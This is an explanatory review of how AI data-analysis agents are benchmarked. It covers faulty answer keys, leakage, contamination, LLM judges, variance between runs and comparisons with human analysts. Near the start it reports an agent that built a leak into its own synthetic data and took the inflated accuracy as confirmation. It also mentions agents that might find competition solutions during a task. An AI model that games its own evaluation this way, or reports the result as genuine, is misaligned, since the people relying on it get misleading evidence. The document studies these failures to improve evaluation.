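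The score does not detect a silent error that leaves the answer unchanged. If the task had asked for average sales, the 25-row table would have earned full marks. An invented figure also passes if it is close enough to the answer key, unless the evaluator reads the execution record. To detect a false positive, the evaluator needs to know that the true answer is no, but for most new research questions nobody knows the true answer. Shuffling the columns avoids this problem by creating data with a known answer.

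Leakage is different because it can raise the score. A common defence is to withhold the test set from the agent. The benchmark in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does this, has a separate agent calculate the score with standard code, and uses another agent to check the record of each run for cheating. Withholding the test set would stop the postcode leak, because the agent couldn't use outcomes it had never received.

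A hidden test set wouldn't stop an agent from using length of stay if the set also contained that column. The model would score higher on the hidden data but be useless at admission, when the length of stay isn't yet known. The benchmark's designers would have to remove the column or check when each value becomes available.

An agent can also create the leak itself. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a MiniMax-M3 agent that tried to reproduce a published method for classifying electrical pulses. The agent generated its own data by giving each class a characteristic curve and adding noise. It later added an "optimisation" that fitted the same kind of curve to each noisy pulse, which largely removed the noise and recovered the features that defined the class. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, exactly matching the improvement in the original paper, and the agent took this as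 confirmation that its analysis was right. The benchmark gave the agent a reward of 0.63.

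## How far can answer keys, judges and scores be trusted?

An agent can solve a task correctly and still score zero if the answer key is wrong. It can also score well without doing the analysis if it has seen the answer before, the question gives the answer away, or it is lucky. Researchers have measured how much each of these problems distorts scores.

### Faulty answer keys

ELT-Bench has 100 tasks in which an agent copies data from several sources into a central database and turns it into finished tables, 203 in all. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent loaded the data correctly in 96 tasks, but only 46 of the 203 tables (22.7%) matched the answer key.

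The team then investigated 81 tasks in which the agent had produced tables that failed the comparison, with 660 rejected columns in total. For each column, a second agent looked for a query that would reproduce the key's values, to find where the first agent's calculation differed from the key's. A data engineer checked every diagnosis. The agent was at fault in 442 columns and the benchmark in the other 218 (33%). Of the 81 tasks, 67 had at least one benchmark fault.

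| Benchmark fault | Columns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program too strict | 156 | The agent gave a growth rate as 0.0441, and the key had 4.41 (per cent) |
| Vague description | 32 | "The 2010 season" in football could start in 2009 or 2010 |
| Wrong values in the key | 30 | The key's "most influential" users ranked 306th by reputation |

The team made the grading program more flexible and removed the 30 columns with wrong values. They kept the vague descriptions because agents should be able to handle ambiguity. With these changes, the same agent passed 66 tables (32.5%). A second agent, which used the same model in a simpler harness, also passed 66, up from 41, so the difference between the two disappeared.

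The audit covered only columns that the grading program had rejected, so it could raise scores but not lower them. If the key contained a mistake and the agent made the same one, the column passed and nobody investigated it.

Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a system can turn a question into a database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked questions for faults whether or not a system had failed them. (Tengjun Jin worked on both audits.) An agent flagged suspicious questions, and SQL experts decided which were faulty. They found faults in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. For example, one question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the key uses a column that includes kindergarten.

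To measure the effect on rankings, the researchers took 100 questions from the larger BIRD set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. The original leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Better answer keys explain only part of this change, because the researchers also reworded 19 questions and corrected the background information in 17. With 100 questions, chance matters too. But the rankings on the uncorrected sample and the full set had a correlation of 0.85, so the sample was not unusual.

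### What a perfect agent would score

Faulty keys put a limit on every agent's score. They can also put a worse agent ahead of a better one. The expected score is:

score = (1 − w) × a + w × m

Here w is the share of questions whose key rejects the right answer, a is the agent's accuracy on the other questions, and m is the share of questions with faulty keys on which the agent gives the same wrong answer as the key.

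An imperfect agent can outscore a perfect one when some answer keys are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 keys are wrong. A perfect agent never matches a wrong key, so it scores 80%. Another agent is right on 90% of the questions with correct keys and makes the same mistake as the key's author on half of the rest. It scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. Jin, Zhu and colleagues found real cases of such shared mistakes. SFT CodeS-15B lost credit on two questions after the keys were corrected because, like the original keys, it had counted duplicates.

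A right answer can still get credit on a faulty question, so the share of faulty questions is not the same as w. If all 48 faulty questions in the BIRD sample had rejected right answers, a perfect system would have scored 52% before the correction, but CHESS scored 62%.

According to the published figures for ELT-Bench, the 30 columns with wrong values are spread over 24 tasks. Each task has its own tables, and one wrong column fails the whole table, so at least 24 of the 203 tables were impossible to pass. A perfect agent could have passed at most 179, or 88%.

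### Programs that pass once

A bad program can also match a correct answer key if the test is too easy. Companies often want a program that updates a table whenever new records arrive, and some records arrive late or twice. Suppose a shop makes sales of $100 and $50, and the system sends the second record twice. A program that doesn't check for duplicates reports $200 instead of $150. If the test data had no duplicates, the same program would report the right total and pass.

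*ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tested programs written by eleven models on 40 tasks. When each program ran once on clean data, 86% to 100% passed, depending on the model. Kothari then delivered the same records late, twice, out of order or after a crash. Among programs that had passed the first test, the share that silently produced a wrong table ranged from 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.2% for Codestral.

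This matters less for a question that someone asks only once, but a benchmark that runs a program once cannot show whether the program is safe to use every day.

### Questions that need no data

An agent can answer some questions without the data files that come with them. For example, a model can say whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude without opening a table of weather stations. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for such shortcuts by withholding the files. Average accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, the question set of InfiAgent-DABench, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData, a test of statistical and causal reasoning.

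To build their own collection, they first removed questions with faults such as missing answers or duplicate options. They then gave the remaining questions to five leading models without the files and dropped any question that at least three answered correctly. The published scores imply that these two steps removed 76 of DAEval's 257 questions (30%), leaving 181.

The rule is simple to apply, but it removes some sound questions. If five models guessed independently on a question with three options, at least three of them would be right 21% of the time. Lucky guesses are very unlikely when the answer is a number with four decimal places.

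After the filtering, every model in the comparison scored lower on QRData, by up to about 21%. Small models with downloadable weights lost the most. Some of this drop may be unrelated to shortcuts, because questions that models can answer without the data are probably easier than the others even with the data.

### How often LLM judges are right

The LLM judge for the fitness-watch plans agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another, but it had a detailed rubric. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the less structured task of reading an agent's run step by step, flagging any errors and explaining them. Three experienced data scientists then checked the flags. The table shows the results for runs on DA-Code.

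| Judge | Right step, right explanation | Right step, poor explanation | No error at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 33 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 15 | 10 |

Only 66 of the 127 flags (52%) identified a real error and explained it correctly. In another 29%, the judge found a real error but explained it badly, which could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. The judges were at a disadvantage because they saw only the steps up to the one they were judging, while the data scientists saw the whole run. These percentages may not apply to the stronger judges that now exist.

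The data scientists did not look for errors that every judge had missed, so the results measure precision (the share of flags that are correct) but not recall (the share of real errors that a judge finds). A judge that flagged one obvious error and overlooked nine others would have perfect precision. Comparing judges gives some idea of what they miss. GPT-OSS-120B correctly explained 33 errors at high effort and Qwen3 only 19, so Qwen3 must have missed or misexplained at least 14.

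Pisupati and colleagues used only 50 of DA-Code's 500 tasks because they did not trust the rest enough. They chose the two categories that seemed most reliable, ran o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every task in them, and dropped the tasks on which fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

In one example, an agent had to fill in a table of purchase statistics and gave an average of 400.75. The grading program marked this wrong because the answer key had 400.7475035663338, although the task included no rounding instructions. The task also required totals and counts, but the key's table had medians and standard deviations. A data scientist who relied on that grade would look for an error in a correct run.

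The selection makes the benchmark's grades more dependable, but the remaining tasks are easier. The other 450 tasks are not necessarily faulty, since some may have been left out because they were too hard for those two models or belonged to other categories.

Judges can also disagree about why a run failed. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 classify the same failures, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.42 to 0.46 for wrong plans, wrong data and wrong implementation. A judge's diagnosis is a useful starting point for reading a run, but a person should confirm it before changing the agent.

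### Answers that the agent has already seen

Many of the benchmarks in the earlier sections draw on Kaggle competitions and notebooks. People publish their winning solutions, and a model's training data may include them. This problem, called contamination, is hard to rule out because companies rarely release their training data.

An agent can also come across a solution while it works. In Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, the researchers describe three ways this can happen. (Bihui Jin is not the Jin of the text-to-SQL audit.)

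- A web search during the task can find the winners' own explanations.
- A developer may have built the agent's library of advice from competition websites, including solutions to the test tasks.
- An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks may have learned from a later competition that reused the solution.

Some developers exclude the test competitions by name, but that doesn't exclude sequels. For example, a gold-medal notebook from the AI Mathematical Olympiad's second Progress Prize competition reuses code from the winning solution to the first. An agent tested on the first could therefore find part of the answer in its notes on the second.

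These concerns apply to the leaderboard of MLE-bench, which has 75 competitions. The best system earned medals in 17% of them in late 2024 and in over 60% in early 2026. But each developer chose what outside material its system could use, and readers could rarely check whether that material included solutions. The leaderboard has paused new submissions to keep results fair and comparable, and Jin and colleagues say these practices are one reason. Some of the improvement is surely real, but the scores do not show how much.

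Jin and colleagues built a benchmark with 12 test competitions and let the agent take advice only from 148 others, none of which the test competitions could have influenced. The advice still raised the agent's score by 123.9%. Advice from past work can therefore help a great deal without leaking answers, so scores with and without it are not comparable. The underlying model may have seen the 12 test competitions in training, but this would affect the agent both with and without the advice.

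### Lucky and unlucky runs

The same agent can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 questions five times. Agent A always gets the same 60 right, while Agent B has a 60% chance of getting each question right in every run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five runs | 60% | 99% |
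| Success in all five runs | 60% | 8% |

Someone who can recognise a right answer might prefer to run Agent B several times. Agent A would be better for producing the same report correctly every month, once the user has found out which questions it can answer.

Ma and colleagues ran each question in the Data Agent Benchmark five times. GPT-5.5 averaged 57% and succeeded at least once on 70% of the questions, with each dataset counting equally. They did not report how often it succeeded in all five runs, but the two figures set a limit. Let x be the share of questions it always got right. On the rest of the 70%, it succeeded in at least one run out of five, so:

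x + 0.2 × (0.70 − x) ≤ 0.57

This gives x ≤ 0.54. GPT-5.5 was consistently right on at most about 54% of the questions, and possibly on far fewer.

Variation between runs is often smaller than the uncertainty from having few tasks. Kothari used five attempts per task, then repeated the whole experiment for all eleven models, and no model's failure rate changed by more than 5.9 percentage points. But Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 48.2% had a 95% confidence interval from 32.8% to 63.6%, because a different set of 40 tasks might have been easier or harder. More runs on the same tasks would hardly narrow that interval.

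An agent that fails none of n independent tasks could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, or 7.5% for 40 tasks.

### Remedies and their costs

Benchmark designers can prevent many of these problems, but the remedies take time and money, and some get in each other's way.

Hiding the answers makes them harder to memorise or look up, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions, but Jin, Zhu and colleagues could check only the 121 with public reference queries. They found faults in 76 of those, so there is little reason to assume that the hidden answers are sound. One compromise is to let independent auditors see the hidden answers.

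New tasks reduce contamination for a while. Ma and colleagues spent about 50 hours on each dataset in their benchmark, including time to check the answers. Because the underlying data were public, they also had to disable network access so that agents could not download the originals.

Auditing an answer key costs less than writing a new benchmark. Jin, Zhu and colleagues built an agent that checks answer keys for $0.44 per question on BIRD Mini-Dev and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow. Experts still had to review its work, since only 228 of the 274 questions it flagged on BIRD Mini-Dev were faulty. It also missed 23 of the 161 faulty questions that an earlier audit had found.

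Some flawed questions can't be fixed by writing a new answer key. Zanoli and colleagues asked three engineers to write new queries for the 30 columns with wrong values, and the results from any two engineers matched only 57.8% of the time on average. The team removed the columns because any new key would have been arbitrary.

Published run records let other people check the grading without paying for the runs again. Ma and colleagues spent $4,346 on 4,680 runs and released all the records. Kothari kept the agents' programs and graded them a second time, with identical results. But public records can contain correct answers, which may end up in the training data of later models.

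### What a result has to report

A percentage and a model's name are not enough to compare two results. A reader also needs to know:

- the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks, and any tasks or answers the evaluators changed;
- the exact model, its settings and its harness, which changed one model's KramaBench score by more than 50 points;
- what the agent could use, including web access, hints, and notes or advice from other tasks;
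- the number of runs per task, and whether the score is the average, the best run or success in every run;
- a margin of error that reflects the number of tasks;
- the grading program or LLM judge, with its instructions and the results of any human check; and
- separate counts of wrong answers, crashes and refusals.

The last item can change the conclusion. When Kothari warned Claude Sonnet 5 about the delivery problems, its silent failure rate fell from 48.2% to 10.5%. But its crash rate rose from 9.0% to 37.0%, so the share of programs that failed in either way fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. (The silent failure rate leaves out some of the programs that crashed, so the figures don't add up exactly.) The warning was still useful, because a crash is easier to notice than a wrong total.

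The benchmark version matters just as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.7% on one version of ELT-Bench and 32.5% on another, and only the grading differed.

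## How do agents compare with human analysts on the same tasks?

An agent that gets 74% of a benchmark's questions right looks weak if trained analysts get nearly all of them right, but competitive if they get 75%. To tell which, researchers need a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Baselines are expensive because skilled people have to spend hours or days on tasks that already have known answers.

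### Writing the key, grading and doing the task

People write answer keys, grade agents' work and sometimes do the tasks themselves. Only people who do the tasks provide a human baseline.

The 11 analysts behind BLADE wrote its answer key, so their choices define a perfect score. The ten data scientists who graded model-written plans for the fitness-watch agent gave the same answer to a rubric question about 80% of the time. That figure measures agreement between graders, not the score a data scientist would get by writing a plan.

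A second person solved each KramaBench task, as a participant in a human baseline would, but that solution helped to settle the answer key. People who helped to settle the key would score close to 100% on it, so Lai and colleagues measured human performance in a separate study.

### Nine practitioners on KramaBench

Nine data-science practitioners each did a subset of the benchmark's 104 tasks. They had the same folders of files and resource limits as the agents. For each task, they submitted a notebook that ran from start to finish and their draft notes. Together they scored 76.75%.

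The practitioners also logged their active time, divided into exploring the data, designing the analysis, coding and debugging. Lai and colleagues do not report these times, so the study gives a baseline for accuracy but not for speed. They also do not say whether the practitioners could use AI assistants. If some used them, the baseline partly measures people working with AI.

Mistakes in the design of the analysis, such as a wrong join, filter or grouping, caused 46% of the practitioners' errors. Another 24% came from a lack of domain knowledge, such as using a consistent definition of a "violation" that differed from the one in the answer key. Choosing the wrong files caused 12%. The rest came from answers in the wrong format (9%) and small differences between versions of a software library (9%).

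Lai and colleagues conclude that the hardest part is deciding what to do with the data, rather than writing the code. The errors attributed to domain knowledge are harder to interpret because some may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, such as the one about potassium levels in the Maltese area.

The errors of format and library version are barely mistakes of analysis. The published percentages are consistent with 33 errors in total, six of them of these two kinds. If each of the six caused a whole task to be marked wrong, ignoring them would raise the human score by almost six points. Agents lose points for the same reasons, so strict marking does not necessarily favour them, but it can change a score by more than the gap between people and the best agents.

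### What a gap of three points can show

In September 2026, Yan and colleagues compared the results of seven harnesses with the human score of 0.768, which they took from the KramaBench study and did not measure again. RADAR with GPT-5.6 Luna had the best automated score, 0.738. The gap of 0.030 equals about three tasks.

The margin of error of about eight points for KramaBench scores comes from the standard error, which estimates how much a score would typically vary between random samples of similar tasks:

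standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n the number of tasks. For a score of 0.75 on 104 tasks, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 104), or about 0.04. The margin of error is roughly twice that. (The formula treats every answer as right or wrong. KramaBench gives some partial credit, so the true figure is probably a little smaller.)

The practitioners and RADAR did the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. Only the tasks that one solved and the other failed help show which is better. Suppose the practitioners solved 12 tasks that RADAR failed, and RADAR solved 9 that they failed. If the two were equally good, each of those 21 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 9 would occur about 66% of the time.

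A gap of three tasks on this benchmark cannot establish that people are better than the agent. The evidence would be strongest if RADAR failed three tasks that the practitioners solved and solved none that they failed. Even then, if each side were equally likely to come out ahead on a task where they differed, all three differences would favor the same side one time in four. If people and agents got different results on a fifth of the tasks, a benchmark would need roughly 850 tasks before a gap of three percentage points exceeded the margin of error.

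The same caution applies now that agents have passed the human score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.4% in the October 2026 tests by Sourati and colleagues, about six tasks above the practitioners. That lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the model had solved every task the practitioners solved and six more. If it had solved seven tasks that they missed but failed one that they solved, the lead would not be significant.

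These calculations leave out the chance variation from sampling only nine practitioners. Each practitioner did 11 or 12 tasks. If underlying accuracy varied between practitioners with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the human score would rise from about 0.042 to 0.053. Lai and colleagues do not report individual scores, so the actual effect is unknown.

### Differences between domains

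The table shows the human scores for each domain beside those of RADAR with two models, as percentages.

| Domain (tasks) | Practitioners | RADAR, GPT-5.6 Luna | RADAR, DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeology (12) | 58.3 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| Astronomy (12) | 70.0 | 70.8 | 62.5 |
| Biomedicine (9) | 100.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Environment (20) | 76.9 | 78.3 | 73.3 |
| Law (30) | 86.7 | 85.3 | 80.0 |
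| Wildfires (21) | 66.2 | 76.1 | 80.9 |
| Overall | 76.8 | 73.8 | 72.3 |

The nine biomedical tasks account for the whole gap between the practitioners and RADAR with Luna. Both average about 74% on the other 95 tasks.

The biomedical result may reflect a real weakness. Lai and colleagues read the records of an earlier agent and found that it had trouble with large workbooks, especially when it had to join clinical data on one sheet with protein measurements on another. But the gap is three tasks out of nine, so it could also be due to chance.

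RADAR outscored the practitioners on wildfires by 10 points with Luna and by 15 with DeepSeek V4-Flash. On archaeology, the practitioners did badly too, scoring the equivalent of seven tasks out of 12, which strengthens the suspicion that some of those questions are unclear. Each archaeology task is worth more than eight points of the domain's score, so one disputed answer can change the ranking.

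An overall human score therefore hides much of the variation between fields. Someone choosing between an analyst and an agent for biomedical work would want the biomedical scores, but those come from only nine tasks, which is far too few to rely on.

### Teams checking published research

A much larger study tested people with and without AI on a different kind of work, checking the analyses in published social-science papers. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, describe seven one-day events that they held between February and November 2024. The 288 participants ranged from master's students to professors. The organisers put them into 103 small teams at random, then randomly chose how each team would work:

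- 33 human-only teams could not use any AI;
- 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked; and
- 35 AI-led teams had to let ChatGPT direct the work.

Members of the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper or look at its data and code. They uploaded the files to ChatGPT, asked it what to do, and ran its code on their own computers if ChatGPT could not run it. The organisers trusted them to follow these rules.

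Every team received a paper, its data and its code, and had seven hours for three tasks. The team first had to reproduce a few selected results by running the original code. It then looked for coding errors, and finally proposed and ran up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds under other reasonable analysis choices. A coding error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims, for instance if the code built a key variable wrongly.

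| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Teams that ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

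The times cover only the teams that succeeded, so the 180-minute average leaves out the 22 AI-led teams that never reproduced the results.

AI-led teams did much worse than human-only and AI-assisted teams on most measures. The human-only and AI-assisted teams differed clearly only in how many major errors they found. After adjusting for team size, skills and software, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that human-only teams found 1.02 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74). The differences in speed and in minor errors found are small enough to be due to chance. In later group discussions, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the measured times show no such gain.

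It is less clear why the AI-assisted teams missed more major errors. They may have relied on ChatGPT to find problems they would otherwise have looked for themselves. The teams could also have differed in effort, since all participants became co-authors of the study regardless of how well their team did. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that skilled programmers may have tried harder in human-only teams, where the result reflected on them alone.

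The human-only teams did best at finding major errors, but they still missed about 78% of the known errors in their paper, an estimate based on the adjusted differences between the groups. The average across all teams was 85%. A human baseline measures what people achieved in the time they had, which may be far from a complete check.

The AI results are now mainly of historical interest. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, with a person passing files and error messages back and forth, whereas an agent runs code and reads the output itself. Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led results as a lower limit on what a fully developed system could do. Twelve papers are also a small sample of social science. The reproduction task required no planning, because the original code already existed and the organisers had run it after small changes, such as correcting file paths.

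### A newer agent on similar work

Agents have become far better at running other people's research code. CORE-Bench tests this by giving an agent a paper's code and data and asking for particular results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored between 92% and 97% on a corrected set of 39 tasks, using OpenAI's Codex harness at different settings. These scores are not directly comparable with the AI-led teams' 37% in the 2024 experiment, which used different papers, but the gap is too large for the choice of papers to be the main explanation.

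Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment with people. Five evaluators, all with a master's degree in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, one result per paper. Each evaluator worked on ten papers, five with GPT-5.4 in Codex and five without AI, making 50 sessions in all. At least one person tried each paper with AI, and at least one tried it without. Sessions could last up to three hours.

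Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the time limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the evaluator only had to start the software. An analyst could do other work while the agent ran, so even a ratio corrected for the time limit might understate how much of the analyst's time the agent saved.

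The agent was also persistent. It fully or partly overcame all but two of the 114 obstacles it recorded, such as missing software packages, while the people working alone left 11 of their 60 unresolved. (The agent recorded problems more readily than people did, so the two totals are not a measure of who had the harder time.)

Nadgir and colleagues measured how long people took, not whether they were right. They had no verified answers to compare with the reproduced results, apart from the figures in the papers, and they deliberately included two papers that earlier checkers could not reproduce perfectly. The five evaluators were also among the study's authors and had helped to choose the papers, although none worked on a paper they had already seen.

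ChatGPT saved no measurable time in the 2024 experiment, while GPT-5.4 halved the time in the 2026 experiment. Better technology probably explains most of this difference. In 2024, people with AI assistance also seemed to miss more major errors in the original code. The 2026 experiment did not include a search for such errors, so it doesn't show whether people who work with a modern agent still miss more of them than people who work alone.

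### A contest with one person barred from AI

Bryan Bischof, head of AI at the investment firm Theory Ventures, helped organise a contest on more realistic business data. The podcaster hugobowne reports in *Benchmarking AI Agents for Real Data Science* that about 150 people took part, using whatever AI tools they wanted. A principal data scientist served as the human baseline and could not use AI, even to complete lines of code.

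The data belonged to a fictional business and included clean tables, system logs and 750,000 PDF documents. Each question was exactly defined and had one correct answer. For example, participants had to find the product with the most seasonal sales, where "seasonal" meant that three consecutive calendar months accounted for more than half of the year's sales. Participants had about two hours to practise on ten example questions with solutions, then three scoring rounds of about an hour and a half each.

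The median score was 23 out of 65. Participants had the most trouble with the documents. Apparently nobody solved the question that required checking every PDF for a particular item and adding up a number from each one that contained it. hugobowne tried the practice questions with Claude Opus 4.6 and got four or five of the ten right.

The account does not give the data scientist's score, so it is unclear whether the AI users did better. Even with that score, one person would be a weak baseline. The successful participants also guided their agents closely, so their scores measure people and agents working together.

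The rules made the comparison harder still, because participants could submit as many answers as they liked without losing points for wrong ones. An agent with a 30% chance of being right on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A person working by hand might manage one or two careful answers in the same time. Bischof considers the rule a flaw because it gave participants no reason to check an answer before submitting it.

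### A commercial test with accountants

The most lopsided result comes from Mercor, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells expert-made data and tests for AI. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, to do simplified versions of four tasks from its own accounting benchmark. They had to search a company's files for the right figures, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The accountants scored about 37% on average, usually in 30 minutes to three hours, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. Mercor had originally designed the tasks so that AI models would fail them, so they contain hidden requirements that build on one another, and overlooking a single number could ruin a score. The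 people who wrote the tasks expected a junior accountant to get only 30%. Barton says the results do not show that accountants are replaceable, since the tasks did not require working with colleagues or clients, or knowing the company. The tasks are also only similar to data analysis, because they had prescribed procedures and the accountants did not have to choose a statistical method or decide what a vague question meant.

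### What a fair comparison needs

People and agents should work from the same files and instructions, but identical conditions can still favour one side. An analyst who has worked at a company for years knows what its managers mean by an "active customer" and can ask a colleague about a strange column. Without these advantages, the analyst is in much the same position as the agent. The comparison is then a fair test of working from files alone, but weaker evidence of which would do better inside the company. To test that, researchers should let the analyst work normally and give the agent the company's documentation and someone to ask.

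The choice of experts matters for the same reason. Lack of domain knowledge caused about a quarter of the KramaBench practitioners' errors, so an archaeologist who can program might have done better on the archaeology tasks and worse on the legal ones. The comparison also depends on whether the baseline is an average or the best person available. On Mercor's tasks, the accountants' scores ranged from 0% to about 90%. Researchers should therefore report both the average and the spread, and describe the participants' experience.

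Researchers need to report which tools the human analysts could use. Banning AI lets a study measure how well people work without it, but many analysts now use it. To find out whether an agent can replace an analyst, it makes more sense to compare the agent with an analyst who uses the usual software, including AI. A study with three groups, like the 2024 experiment, can make both comparisons.

Agents and human analysts should have the same time limit and number of attempts, or the study should report results at several limits. In Nadgir and colleagues' study, five of the evaluators' sessions without AI ended at three hours with no result. Some of those might have succeeded with another hour, whereas extra time would have made no difference to agents that had already finished. Studies should not compare an agent's best score from five runs with a person's score from a single attempt.

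Incentives are harder to match, because people get bored and work harder for a bonus, while agents do not. A participant who gets the same reward for a careless answer may not check it. Paying for correct answers would better measure what people can do, though a flat fee may be closer to ordinary working conditions.

Human and agent answers should be scored by the same rules. Graders who have to use judgement should not know whether a person or an agent produced the work. Someone should also review disputed answers from both groups. An audit that looks only at the agent's rejected answers, as in the corrected version of ELT-Bench, can raise the agent's score while leaving a human baseline unchanged.

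### Counting the time spent checking

Agents are cheap to run. With GPT-5.6 Luna, RADAR took an average of 75 seconds per KramaBench task, and all 104 tasks cost $1.24, or about one cent each. At $60 an hour, one minute of an analyst's time costs more than 80 times as much as one of the agent's answers. The cost of using an agent therefore depends mostly on how long someone spends checking and repairing its work.

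Suppose an analyst checks every answer from an agent, finds all the wrong ones and redoes those by hand. The average time per task is then:

time with the agent = c + (1 − p) × h

If an analyst checks every answer from the agent and redoes the wrong ones by hand, the average time per task is c + (1 − p)h, where c is the time to check an answer, p is the share of the agent's answers that are right, and h is the time to do the task by hand. For a task that takes two hours by hand and an agent that is right 75% of the time, a 30-minute check gives an average of 30 + 0.25 × 120 = 60 minutes, half the time the task takes by hand. If the check takes 90 minutes, the average is 120 minutes, the same as doing the task by hand.

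An agent's reproduction of a published result is quick to check because someone can compare the new figure with the one in the paper. If that takes five minutes and a reproduction by hand takes 82, even an agent that succeeds only 37% of the time would cut the average time to about 57 minutes. Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point about cheap automatic screening, citing an estimate that reproducing a paper costs about $365. But a manager with a new question has no published figure to compare with, so a proper check may mean reading the code and repeating part of the analysis.

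Agents would be more helpful if they could indicate which answers need attention. After each CORE-Bench task, Nadgir and colleagues asked five versions of the Codex agent how confident they were. The agents succeeded in 93% of the runs but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. An analyst who checked only the low-confidence answers would have checked most of the correct ones too, and could still have missed mistakes.

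Teams can also fall behind on checking AI output. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Farach et al. (2026) asked teams to produce a research paper using several AI tools. Based on the teams' notes and logs, AI appeared to produce material faster than the teams could evaluate it together, and private conversations with AI appeared to make it harder to keep a shared understanding of the work. This was a pilot study, so it does not show how common these problems are.

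The same accounting should apply to people. The KramaBench practitioners missed about a quarter of the available points, and a company that relied on their answers would also need someone to check them. A fair comparison would measure the accuracy and total cost of each option after checking. It would also have to measure how many mistakes the checkers catch. The formula assumes they catch every one, but even the human-only teams in the 2024 experiment missed most of the known errors.

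## Do AI analysts disagree with one another as human analysts do?

Comparing an agent's score with a human analyst's works best when the question has one right answer. On open research questions, even experts reach different conclusions from the same data. Researchers have therefore begun to run many AI analysts on the same question and compare the disagreements among them with those among human analysts.

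### How far human experts disagree

In a many-analyst study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the records of 2,053 professional footballers and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where a value above 1 means that darker-skinned players had higher odds of a red card.

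The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and many of their choices could reasonably have been different. For example, the data listed each player's current league, but the red cards came from his whole career, so analysts could disagree about whether to control for league. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs and expertise nor their ratings of one another's work explained the spread.

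Two later studies were larger. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive effects, and their recorded design choices explained very little of the variation. In finance, 164 teams tested six hypotheses about a market. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the spread between those teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

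One expert's answer is therefore a poor standard for judging an agent. Suppose a benchmark had used one of the 29 football teams, picked at random, as its answer key. The chance that a second team agreed with it about whether the effect was significant would be:

(20 × 19 + 9 × 8) / (29 × 28) = 56%

An agent that always answered "significant" without opening the data would agree with the answer key 69% of the time. BLADE reduces this problem by collecting choices from several experts.

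### Why the estimand has to be fixed

Some apparent disagreement arises because analysts answer different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the immigration teams tested several hypotheses, because the data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy. If immigration reduced support for housing aid but not for pensions, two teams could report different results and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where a researcher starts with a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

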